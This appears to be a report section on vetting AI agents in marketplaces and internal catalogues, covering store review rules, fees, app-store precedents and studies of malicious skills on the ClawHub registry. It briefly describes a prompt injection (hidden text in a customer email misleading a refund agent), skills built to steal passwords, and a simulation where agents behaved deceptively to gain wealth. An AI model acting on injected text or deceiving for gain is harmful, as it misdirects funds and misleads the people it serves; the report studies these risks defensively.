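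The last two questions in the table are the reason to keep the spending cap in the retailer's own payment system, because a cap inside the supplier's agent could stop working if the supplier changes the agent.

### Updates, monitoring and removal

Google requires a supplier to submit a product for another review if a change affects its compliance with the listing requirements, according to Google Cloud. A supplier that edits the price or the Agent Card must also have that section reviewed again. These rules only cover changes that the supplier recognises as relevant. A supplier that rewrites two sentences of the refund agent's instructions to make it accept customers' claims more readily might not think the change affects any listing requirement.

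In guidance for companies that sell through its marketplace, Microsoft warns that updates to prompts, models and guardrails can change what an agent does and costs, "often immediately and across tenants", meaning for many customers at once. Neither the store nor the retailer's board has to approve such an update before it takes effect.

The retailer has better control of agents that its own staff submit to the catalogue. According to a 2025 version of Microsoft's instructions, administrators can act on pending updates as well as pending publications in its admin centre. With containers, the retailer can also decide when to install a new version. If an agent runs on the supplier's servers, the retailer shouldn't rely only on a contractual promise of notice. It could also rerun the 500 old claims every week. If the error rate rose from 1 percent to 5 percent, the retailer would find about 25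 mistakes in the weekly run instead of five. A rise to 1.5 percent would be much harder to see, because it would add only two or three.

Google's gallery helps with monitoring in two ways. Thomas reports that the platform gives every agent its own secure identity for an audit trail. Google also opens a public issue tracker for each agent after launch, where users report bugs. The board could read the tracker before approving the agent, and the owner could check it weekly afterwards.

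Removal also has two parts. The retailer can stop its own staff from using the agent, and the store can stop selling it to others. Google's publishing guides don't cover what happens to existing customers when Google takes an agent off sale, so the retailer shouldn't count on the store to switch off a faulty one. Microsoft says that deleting an agent in its system also permanently deletes the associated files. Blocking the agent first would stop it while the retailer saves any records it needs for disputes.

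### When sharing agents saves money

The main economic argument for an internal catalogue, made by Deloitte, is that departments can reuse agents instead of duplicating them. Deloitte gives no figures for the savings. It also has an interest in marketplaces beyond its consulting work, since by April 2026 Google's gallery listed a Deloitte agent for import tariffs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a business unit spends $60,000 to build a refund agent. Preparing it for other units to use, with documentation and more general settings, costs another $40,000. Each additional unit then spends $15,000 to adapt it.

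| Units that use the agent | Every unit builds its own | One unit builds and the others adapt | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $100,000 | –$40,000 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $115,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $300,000 | $160,000 | $140,000 |
| 10 | $600,000 | $235,000 | $365,000 |

Most of the savings come from a few popular agents, while each agent that nobody else wants loses money. The retailer could avoid much of these losses by listing every agent in the register, where other departments can find it, and preparing an agent for wider use only when a second department asks for it. It would still have to check every agent for safety.

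Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that shared protocols make it cheap to combine specialised agents from many outside suppliers. A firm has to maintain 190 connections if 20 agents all connect directly to one another, but only 20 if each agent connects once to a common protocol. A specialist can also spread the cost of keeping up with new rules, such as changes in consumer law, over many customers.

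They show that the arrangement is stable only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of agents involved in it. For example, one agent might read the courier's evidence, another might look for fraud and a third might pay. Testing each agent alone is fairly cheap, because the retailer can reuse its tests. But the retailer also has to check whether the agents work together, since the payment agent may misinterpret the fraud agent's "low risk". If every new combination needs new tests, much of the saving disappears.

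Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for agents in firms, make two testable predictions. Adding another supplier should cost about the same no matter how many there already are, and total coordination costs per task should stay stable as the market grows. They acknowledge that AI could also make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, which would favour larger firms that buy less from outside.

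### Dependence on the store's operator

An operator that reviews agents also writes the store's rules, some of which favour its other businesses. Google Cloud requires suppliers to host their products mainly on Google Cloud, and a listing must lead to "meaningful Google Cloud consumption" by the customer. To appear in the Gemini Enterprise app, an agent must also use Google's Gemini model or another model deployed through Google's platform, according to Google Cloud. Google's documentation isn't entirely consistent, because its page on AI agents allows suppliers to sell some agents that run on other infrastructure.

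Under Microsoft's rules, a supplier's listing can't mention that the product is also available on another cloud marketplace or compare the product with a competitor's. The retailer therefore has to look elsewhere for comparisons.

Existing contracts can also affect which agent a firm buys. Large customers often promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider, and Microsoft counts eligible marketplace purchases towards that promise dollar for dollar. If the retailer has promised to spend $1 million and expects to use only $900,000, an eligible refund agent for $80,000 would seem almost free, because the retailer has already committed the money. It might buy that agent over a better one sold elsewhere for $50,000.

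The retailer can make it easier to leave a marketplace. Deloitte recommends that a marketplace support different frameworks and tools, and the retailer could keep its spending caps, logs and test claims in its own systems. Google requires suppliers to offer the same features in its store as they do elsewhere, so the retailer may be able to buy the same agent directly from the supplier.

### Fees and the bill

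Google's fees are currently low. Under Google Cloud's *Vendor Net Revenue Schedule* (2025), suppliers keep 97 percent of a standard sale and up to 98.5 percent of the largest negotiated deals and of renewals. On a $100,000 contract at the standard rate, Google would keep $3,000, compared with $20,000 at the old rate of 20 percent. Reuters' *Google to slash amount it keeps from sales on its cloud marketplace* (2021) reported the cut, citing CNBC. But Google sets the fee and could raise it again once suppliers and buyers find it hard to leave.

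On Amazon's store, AWS invoices the customer and pays the seller once the customer has paid, as AWS's *Go to market* explains for negotiated offers. Google's store also handles billing, which saves the retailer from setting up a new supplier in its accounts. However, if a supplier on Google's store charges by usage, the supplier's own software measures the usage and reports it to Google, so the retailer should compare the bill with the refunds in its payment system.

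Thomas claims that the store shortens purchasing by up to 50 percent and that suppliers close deals 112 percent larger. Faster purchasing would help the retailer, as long as its board still has time to test the agent. Larger deals help sellers, but the article gives no baseline for the comparison. The deals may be larger because big companies prefer to buy through a marketplace.

### Ratings

Buyers who can't test every agent will rely on ratings. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 percent of agents behaved deceptively during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents gained wealth 234 percent faster than honest ones. The paper attributes this to the lack of institutions that could punish cheating. This is one simulation, and its agents were trying to accumulate wealth, which a refund agent doesn't do. But the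 suppliers of refund agents do want to make money, and they could choose which customers write their reviews.

The usage figures in Deloitte's internal catalogue can mislead even if nobody cheats. If the head of customer service told all the clerks to use the refund agent, it would become one of the most popular agents in the catalogue, however many mistakes it made. Feedback from clerks would leave out the customers who were wrongly refused refunds, because those customers don't use the catalogue. A better rating would be the share of the agent's decisions that an independent audit found to be wrong, which the retailer could calculate from its own records.

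## What does app-store review teach about vetting agents?

The agent stores described above are new, and their operators publish little about how many agents they reject. Apple has reviewed other companies' apps since 2008 and publishes figures every year, as Google does for its Play store. Ordinary apps should be easier to vet than agents, so a weakness in app review is likely to be worse in an agent store.

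### How Apple and Google review an app

Apple checks every new app and update against published rules. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, software scans each app for malware and experts review each one. The software also looks for copies of other apps and suspicious changes in updates, which gives reviewers more time for difficult cases (Apple, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026).

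Apple's *App Review*, a guide for developers, describes the rest of the process. The developer supplies a demo account if the app needs a login. On average, Apple reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours. When it rejects an app, it names the guidelines the app broke, and the developer can fix the app, write to the reviewers or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Developers can also appeal when Apple removes an app from the store.

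Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each (an invented figure) and worked six hours a day, Apple would need nearly 700 reviewers at work every day of the year. That workload helps explain why Apple uses software to pick out suspicious submissions.

Google verifies developers' identities and makes them run checks for common mistakes, such as broken privacy policy links, before it reviews an app. It runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and rechecks apps after publication. Human reviewers use Google's generative AI models to find malicious patterns faster.

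### What the yearly figures leave out

The 2025 figures below come from Google and from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The 2024 figures come from AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions Apple reviewed | About 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
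| Submissions Apple rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Apps Apple removed from its store | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apps Google blocked before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |

Apple's app removals doubled, but Apple attributes 72,271 of the 2025 removals to a cleanup of outdated apps, so the total is a poor guide to how many of the removed apps were dangerous.

Most of Apple's rejections are for poor work. About 65 percent cited its performance rules, which cover crashes, unfinished apps and misleading descriptions, while 7 percent cited its safety rules. Privacy comes under a separate heading, and a submission can break several rules at once. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected. Some of those developers probably fixed a fault and others probably persuaded Apple that it was wrong, but Apple doesn't report how many did each.

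The figures also don't measure how many harmful apps got through. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still occasionally pass Apple's review. Google blocked 26 percent fewer apps in 2025 than in 2024 and attributes the drop to its defences deterring bad developers. But the number would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting bad apps.

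An independent auditor could settle this by testing a random sample of admitted apps. If the auditor tested 300 apps from Apple's store and found none harmful, up to about 1 percent of the store's 2.17 million apps, or roughly 21,700, could still be harmful. The auditor would need a much larger sample to reassure users. An agent store could commission the same kind of audit, and the result would be more useful to the retailer than a count of rejected agents.

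### What carries over to agents

An agent store can copy much of this process, including identity checks, published rules, automated scans before human review, and repeated checks after publication. It can also limit agents' access to data, as app stores do with apps. Google says it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. These limits work on agents for the same reason the refund agent's spending cap does.

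The approval itself carries over less well to agents. When Apple approves an app, it has examined the program that users will run. Its rules require apps to be self-contained (guideline 2.5.2) and forbid them to run code that changes what they do. Some developers break these rules. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after approval, equivalent to 2.7 percent of the apps in the store. Examples include calculator and puzzle apps that turned into tools for financial fraud. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) names Freecash as one app that Apple removed for changing after approval.

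Those developers had to deceive Apple, whereas a supplier can change an agent's model or instructions without breaking a rule. An agent's behaviour can also depend on what it reads. If a customer's email contains hidden text saying that the courier has confirmed the loss, the agent might treat the loss as confirmed, even though its code hasn't changed since the store approved it.

A store's approval therefore mostly shows how the agent handled the reviewers' test cases on one date, so the retailer still needs the repeated tests and the payment cap suggested earlier.

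### The GPT Store

OpenAI ran the first large trial of an app store for AI products when it opened its GPT Store in 2024. A "GPT" was a custom version of ChatGPT that people could make by writing instructions, without programming. They could also upload files or connect the GPT to outside services. OpenAI claimed there were more than three million GPTs.

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, examined the store as of March 2024. Many GPTs had short, vague descriptions, and in extreme cases the descriptions exaggerated or misstated what the GPT could do. Unlike other app stores, the GPT Store showed no user ratings or reviews, so users had little to check a description against. Ratings can mislead, as the previous section explained, but a store without them depends even more on its own review process.

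*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most popular GPTs. Of these, 409 used no outside service, 79 used one and 12 used two or more, so most were closer to chatbots than to agents. OpenAI required any GPT that sent data to an outside service to link to that service's privacy policy. Yan and colleagues found 109 service domains, of which 92 had an accessible link. The rest had faults such as broken links, server errors or a link to a company's homepage. (The listed faults add up to 18, although 109 minus 92 is 17.) One GPT still had a placeholder address from a template.

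About one domain in six failed a check that a simple program could run. Yan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI required the links but didn't review what they led to. Their test was lenient, since a working link can lead to a policy that the service ignores. It also covered only the most popular GPTs, which probably get more attention from their makers than the rest.

Outsiders also found the store hard to study. OpenAI blocked automated data collection, so Yan and colleagues wrote software that imitated a person's mouse clicks on a Mac. A store that wants independent checks could publish the data in a form that researchers can download.

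OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. People can no longer create them on personal accounts, according to *Creating and editing GPTs*. For Enterprise customers, the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, according to *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. OpenAI says their replacement, plugins, combines instructions, files and connected apps, so the retirement isn't evidence that the store's review failed.

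### What OpenAI checks now

OpenAI began accepting apps for ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Developers now submit plugins to a directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A plugin can contain skills, a connection to the developer's own server, or both. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to external tools.

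OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* lists what a developer must provide. OpenAI first verifies the developer's identity and scans the plugin. For a plugin with a server, the developer also supplies a test account, a video, five cases where the plugin should act and three where it shouldn't. The retailer could usefully copy the three cases where the plugin shouldn't act. One could test whether its refund agent refuses a claim for a parcel that the customer has already returned.

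Eight cases are still very few. If the refund agent got one claim in ten wrong, it would have a 43 percent chance of passing all eight if they were typical. The developer also chooses the cases, so the real chance is probably higher, unless OpenAI's reviewers add harder ones.

OpenAI does more after publication, scanning each plugin's server daily, which should catch some changes that a single approval would miss. But it keeps only each tool's name, description and inputs, and has no copy of the server's code, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The table applies these rules to an imaginary refund plugin.

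| The supplier's change | OpenAI's check | When users get the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool that cancels orders | Automated checks on the new tool | After it passes |
| Rewrites the description of the refund tool | Automated checks, with the old description in use meanwhile | After it passes |
| Deletes a tool | None needed | When a scan notices |
| Changes the server so that the refund tool accepts weaker evidence | None, if the published definition still fits | Immediately |

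The last change is the most dangerous for the retailer because the tool would still be called "create refund" and still ask for an order number, so comparing definitions would show nothing unusual.

The refund plugin might not get into the directory, because OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar plugins that carry out money transfers and it's unclear whether a refund counts as one. The guidelines also require plugins to be suitable for users as young as 13. OpenAI wrote these rules for a public directory. A firm can set up a private connection without public review, but it would then have to do all the vetting itself.

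### When the operator competes with its sellers

Apple takes a commission on many digital sales in its store, sells its own software, and decides which competing apps to admit. A 2026 dispute shows why outsiders find it hard to judge such decisions. Apple blocked updates to several popular "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software by describing what they want. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) notes that these apps compete with Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps, and can be used to build software that never passes through the App Store. Apple replied that it has no rule specifically against vibe coding apps and cited guideline 2.5.2.

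That guideline protects users by keeping an app close to what Apple approved, but it also protects Xcode, Apple's own development tool. Outsiders could check whether Apple enforces it as strictly against apps that don't compete with its products.

Apple faces a harder version of this problem with agents, since many of them write and run code to do their work. In May 2026 it was designing a way to admit apps with agents, but no details were available, according to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026). If Apple relaxes the guideline for agents, its approval will be weaker evidence of what an app does later. If it keeps the guideline as it is, it will exclude many useful agents, including some that compete with its own.

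OpenAI has a similar conflict. Its guidelines ask plugins to offer something ChatGPT can't already do, which keeps clutter out of the directory but also gives OpenAI a reason to refuse competitors. If a supplier published a plugin that sorts complaints and OpenAI later built the same function into ChatGPT, the plugin would no longer meet the guideline, even though it hadn't changed. OpenAI also decides which plugins to promote, and developers can't ask for promotion. Google's rule about which models agents in its Gemini Enterprise app may use, described earlier, raises the same concern.

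The company that made a decision usually also hears the appeal. In 2025, Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6 percent. It also received 10,127 appeals from developers whose accounts it had closed and restored 499 accounts, or 4.9 percent. Apple says most of these cases involve fraud or illegality, which is plausible, but a company that removed apps carelessly and ignored appeals could report the same numbers.

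### Courts, EU law and agent stores

*Epic v. Apple* began in 2020, after Apple removed Fortnite from its App Store because the game's maker, Epic Games, had added its own payment system. In 2021 a federal judge in California rejected most of Epic's claims but ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt for undermining the order, partly by charging up to 27 percent on purchases made outside the app, and banned any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a complete ban went too far. The case is mainly about payments and commissions, and it left Apple free to decide which apps to admit.

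The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to allow competing app stores and to let developers direct customers to offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting developers' ability to direct customers to such offers. Developers in the EU can now use other app marketplaces, though Apple still checks those apps in a more limited process called notarisation. A developer whom Apple rejects from its App Store can therefore try another marketplace, which weakens Apple's position as both judge and competitor.

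The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict something because it is illegal or breaks their terms. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free complaint process that doesn't rely on automation alone, and users can take a dispute to an outside body. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers the App Store under this law.

A 2019 EU regulation also gives business users a right to complain. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* reports 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which Apple processed in about four days on average. So few complaints could mean that developers are satisfied, or that they don't know about the process or expect nothing from it.

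Whether these rules reach agent stores depends on who uses the store:

- The Digital Markets Act covers only services that the Commission has designated, such as Apple's App Store and Google Play. An agent store doesn't fall under it just by resembling them. The usual threshold includes 45 million monthly users in the EU, which a store for firms is unlikely to reach but a directory inside ChatGPT might.
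- The Digital Services Act probably covers an external agent store that shows suppliers' listings to the public. It wouldn't cover an internal catalogue that only staff can see.
- The 2019 regulation was written for services that connect businesses with consumers, so a store that sells only to firms seems to fall outside it.

OpenAI says it tells developers which checks their plugin failed and takes appeals by email, but it also reserves the right to remove any plugin "for any reason without notice". In the EU, the duty to give reasons probably limits that right. Elsewhere, the refund agent's supplier would mostly depend on OpenAI's goodwill. In *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer _millie.on asked where to find the reason for a rejection and was told to answer the rejection email and explain the grounds for an appeal. A single complaint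 can't show how common such cases are.

### App store, agent store and internal catalogue

The retailer's own catalogue avoids some of these conflicts but creates others.

| | Apple's App Store | External agent store | Internal catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Earns commission and sells competing products, but needs users to trust the store | Earns fees or sells cloud services, and may have agents of its own | Earns nothing from sales, but its managers may favour their own agents or refuse too many |
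| Appeal rights | Appeal board inside Apple, and outside dispute bodies in the EU | Depend on the store's terms, with some rights in the EU if the store is public | Whatever the firm decides |
| Transparency | Yearly figures on rejections, removals and appeals | Published rules, but few figures | Records open to the board, usually closed to customers |

The people who run an internal catalogue can have a conflict of interest even though they sell nothing. If the IT department builds agents and also runs the catalogue, it might reject customer service's refund agent and recommend its own. The governance board could have someone outside both departments hear appeals. It should also count how often appeals succeed, since a department that never wins will probably stop asking and run its agents elsewhere.

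Some of the tools for an internal catalogue already exist. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that teams share under permissions set by their firm. For custom GPTs, OpenAI lets a firm limit staff to outside products it has approved. When a GPT's owner leaves the firm, OpenAI passes it to an administrator and marks it as unassigned so someone can review it. The retailer's register should do the same, because an agent whose owner has left can keep paying refunds with nobody responsible for it.

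The internal catalogue's biggest advantage is its small size. Apple can't closely retest 2.17 million apps, but the retailer could retest all 300 of its agents every year by doing six a week. It could also count how many of the agents it approved turned out to be harmful, which outsiders can't do for apps using Apple's figures.

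## What happened in the first open registries of agent skills?

An open registry has fewer checks than any of the stores described so far. The best-studied one is ClawHub, a public site where people share skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users run on their own computers. OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026, and attackers soon uploaded hundreds of skills designed to harm its users. Researchers have since examined ClawHub and similar registries in several large studies, which also show how well software can vet what an agent installs.

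### What a skill contains and who could publish one

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent reads this file and follows it, running any accompanying scripts with the user's permissions. For example, a retailer could install a skill that teaches its refund agent to read a courier's tracking records. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found executable code in 44.3 percent of them. The rest contained only text, which can also do damage because the agent may act on it.

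In early February 2026, anyone could publish on ClawHub if their account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. ClawHub had nothing like Apple's review of every app.

Studies of these registries count three different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the retailer finds the courier skill on ClawHub:

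- A *flag* means that a scanner, a program that looks for warning signs, has marked the skill as suspicious. It might do so only because the skill needs a password for the courier's system.
- A *confirmed vulnerability* means that a person has checked the skill and found a real weakness, which the author probably left by accident. For example, a customer's message might be able to make the skill run a harmful command.
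- *Confirmed malice* means that a person has found evidence that the author built the skill to do harm, such as stealing the retailer's passwords.

### The malicious skills of February 2026

The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the first audit on 1 February. Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious. One of its researchers validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign. Most were disguised as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and designed to steal passwords, private files or money.

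Two other groups counted malicious skills in the same week. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) traced the uploads to particular accounts, and Antiy searched the registry's past and current contents.

| Source | Date | Malicious skills | What the source searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Uploads from seven accounts |
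| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository, including skills it had since removed |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | ClawHub as it grew to more than 10,700 skills |

Antiy's count of 1,184 came eleven days before Koi's count of 824, so the figures 341, 824 and 1,184 don't show a problem that kept growing. Koi's later count may be lower because its scans would miss any skill that someone uploaded and ClawHub removed between scans.

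Antiy counted 798 more skills than OpenSourceMalware, and 773 of them came from three accounts. OpenSourceMalware had already named one of these accounts as the largest uploader, and it was the source of 323 of the additional skills. The other two accounts, with 390 and 60 skills, were missing from OpenSourceMalware's list.

This is also why sources disagree about the largest account. OpenSourceMalware attributes 354 skills to it and Antiy attributes 677. Antiy's timeline also lists 354 uploads from that account on 31 January, so the lower number seems to be an early count and the higher one a total up to 5 February. The two also judged some skills differently. For one smaller account, OpenSourceMalware counted 16 skills and Antiy only 10, although a later count that includes past uploads should be at least as high. OpenSourceMalware's total also includes at least one skill that its own article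 describes as harmless at the time.

Koi's first figure is the best evidence of malicious skills, because a person checked each one. Antiy analysed typical samples in detail and classified the whole batch under one malware name. Koi doesn't say whether a person validated the 483 skills it added by 16 February. Koi's total of 824 also seems to include skills ClawHub had already removed, so dividing it by 10,700 wouldn't give the share of malicious skills on the site that day.

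None of these counts measures how many people lost anything. Antiy found 60 malicious skills still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. But Li and colleagues note that automated copying inflates ClawHub's download figures, and some people who downloaded a skill may never have used it.

### What ClawHub changed

Accounts of the first few days differ. On 3 February, OpenSourceMalware wrote that most of the skills it had reported were still online and that OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, apparently wasn't going to remove them. Antiy dates a notice of their manual removal to the same day, and two days later it found that most were gone.

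Steinberger also added a way for users to report skills. Each user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub would automatically hide any skill that three different users reported. Reporting helps only if users notice a problem. Because accounts were easy to get, three people could also hide a competitor's skill.

According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, and with its own system, ClawScan. It also began blocking downloads of skills flagged as malicious.

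*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for checking skills as it stood on 31 May. VirusTotal checks a skill's files for known malware. A second scanner looks for risky patterns in the code and text, and a third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks whether the skill requests too much power. ClawScan then uses a language model to reach a verdict from these results and information about the skill's origin. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are describing their own tools.

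Of the 67,453 skills with a verdict, ClawScan rated 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent (206 skills) malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, which controls a television device, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. Koc and colleagues consider it genuine, but it could take commands through channels its author hadn't properly disclosed. The released data contains no human judgements, so all of these verdicts, including the 206 malicious ones, are only flags.

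### What a flag is worth

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of skills reported as suspicious at three marketplaces in March 2026. The share was 46.8 percent at ClawHub, 23 percent at Skills.sh and 6 percent at SkillsDirectory. If those reports were accurate, suspicious skills were nearly eight times as common at ClawHub as at SkillsDirectory.

Much of the difference between marketplaces probably comes from the scanners, since each marketplace used its own. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran a single Cisco scanner on skills from two of the marketplaces, it flagged 16.7 percent at ClawHub and 14.0 percent at Skills.sh. Five scanners had all checked 27,111 of the Skills.sh skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

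They then drew a random sample of skills that both the Cisco scanner and a language model had flagged as high-risk, and had a language model compare each skill with the software project it belonged to. For example, a skill that deletes files looks alarming on its own but makes sense in a project for cleaning up disks. Of 2,887 cases, only 15, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious.

This suggests that most of the flagged skills weren't malicious, but the figure is less certain than it looks. The model read at most three files of code from each project, and a careful attacker could surround a malicious skill with a convincing project. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small is still compatible with about 15 percent being malicious. The test also left out ClawHub, where the known attacks happened, because its skills don't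 link to a project. Skills with a harmless purpose can also contain accidental vulnerabilities.

In another widely cited study, Liu and colleagues found that 26.1 percent of 31,132 skills contained at least one vulnerability. Holzbauer and colleagues report that these skills came from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. According to Koc and colleagues, the study combined pattern-matching with a language model, so the 26.1 percent is better read as the share of skills flagged, even though the study calls them vulnerable.

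### What people found when they checked

Li and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to confirm which flags were real vulnerabilities. They scanned all of ClawHub as it stood in March, and people then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by their four main detectors. The table shows three of those detectors.

| Possible flaw | Skills flagged | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
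| Code that could run an attacker's commands | 848 | 315 | 37% |
| Printing a password or other secret where the agent's model can read it | 433 | 22 | 5% |
| Using outside software with a known flaw that the agent's input could trigger | 1,419 | 47 | 3% |

At least one of these flaws appeared in 381 skills, or 0.8 percent of the registry, and three skills had two. The fourth detector looked for risky installation commands, and people confirmed 192 of the 202 commands it flagged in installation instructions. So a flag's reliability depends heavily on what the scanner is looking for.

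The 0.8 percent and 26.1 percent figures are compatible because the two studies used different definitions and covered different marketplaces. The 0.8 percent is a lower bound, since Li and colleagues' code scanner covers only two programming languages and none of their scanners catches everything. They left out deliberate malice, so the figure doesn't measure how many attackers remained on ClawHub.

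Experts disagreed about some of the 848 code flags. When a second researcher reviewed them all separately, the agreement score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements were about whether an outsider could influence a particular input. Li and colleagues also tried to replace the human reviewers with a language model, but the version whose confirmations were most often correct missed more than a third of the real flaws.

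Confirming a flaw often didn't lead to a fix either. Six months later, 83 percent of the 381 skills were still on ClawHub, and people had downloaded them 529,181 times. Authors had fixed only 1.7 percent of the known flaws in outside software, although they had updated more than half of the affected skills.

### How often the scanners are right

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examines the ClawHub registry in June 2026, when it had 65,175 skills. Three scanners each gave a clear verdict on 61,990 of them and disagreed on 23,702, or 38 percent. The 62 percent agreement rate overstates the scanners' consistency, because nearly all the skills they agreed on had no flags. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

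Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so two annotators with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their differences, they agreed that 69 deserved a flag, meaning the skill had a definite problem that a person should review, whether or not it was malicious. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

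| Scanner | Share of its flags that were right | Share of problem skills it caught | Share of other skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Pattern-matching | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

Using all three scanners together would have helped little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills had a real problem. The language-model scanner alone flagged about 97 skills, 65 of them correctly. All three together would have flagged about 122, 70 of them correctly, so reviewers would have had 25 more skills to check and found only about five more with real problems. All three scanners would have missed the remaining 37.

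The rates may not apply to the rest of ClawHub, because the 276 were skills whose files exactly matched a copy from March. VirusTotal also looks worse on this test than it would on a test for malware, which it is built to find. Koc and colleagues argue that scanners give different results because they check for different things. In their data, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them but three quarters of those rated suspicious. VirusTotal's result on the malicious skills is a good reason to keep an antivirus check, but it isn't independent evidence that VirusTotal works, because its results helped determine ClawHub's verdicts.

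### Has scanning made ClawHub safer?

No study has used the same method to compare ClawHub before and after scanning. Koi found that 12 percent of skills were malicious in its first audit, and ClawHub's own system rated 0.3 percent as malicious at the end of May. However, a person checked the first figure and software produced the second, and the registry had grown more than twentyfold in between. The second figure also includes tools that help their users abuse websites, not only skills that attack the person who installs them.

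ClawHub also removed much of the February campaign by hand, so those removals can't be credited to scanning. Blocking downloads has probably prevented some harm since then, but the amount is unknown. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026, but we can't infer from these five how many others got through.

ClawHub could test its scanners on malicious skills that outsiders reported after February, by checking what result each scanner had given before the report. The 341 malicious skills from Koi's first audit would be too easy a test, because antivirus companies have had months to learn to recognise them. Independent researchers would need ClawHub's help with either test. Xiong and Zhang report that the public copy of ClawHub's skill files went offline during their study, and that ClawHub stopped showing users' comments.

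### What this means for a firm's own store

A curated store could have stopped most of the February uploads without any scanner. Two accounts published 90 percent of the skills Antiy counted (1,067 of 1,184). If ClawHub had limited each new account to ten skills, the twelve accounts on Antiy's list could have published at most 74. Attackers could have opened more accounts, but identity checks like those Google and Amazon run on sellers would have made that slower and riskier. The 12 percent from Koi's audit is therefore a poor guide to what a firm would find in a store with known suppliers.

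A registry that keeps out criminals can still contain skills with accidental flaws. Li and colleagues found their 381 skills by looking for mistakes that well-meaning authors make, and the retailer's own staff could make the same ones. Choosing popular skills doesn't help much, since the flawed ones had a median of 1,154 downloads, slightly more than the 1,041 for the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang also found that 78 percent of skills had no stars and no comments, so buyers had no user opinions to go on for most of them.

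Downloads are more useful for deciding what to review first. The top 10 percent of skills accounted for 46.93 percent of all downloads, so reviewing only those would cover nearly half. For ClawHub in June, that would have meant about 6,500 skills. Li and colleagues labeled roughly 80 cases a day over about two person-months, and at that pace one reviewer would need about four months. A full review of each skill would take much longer.

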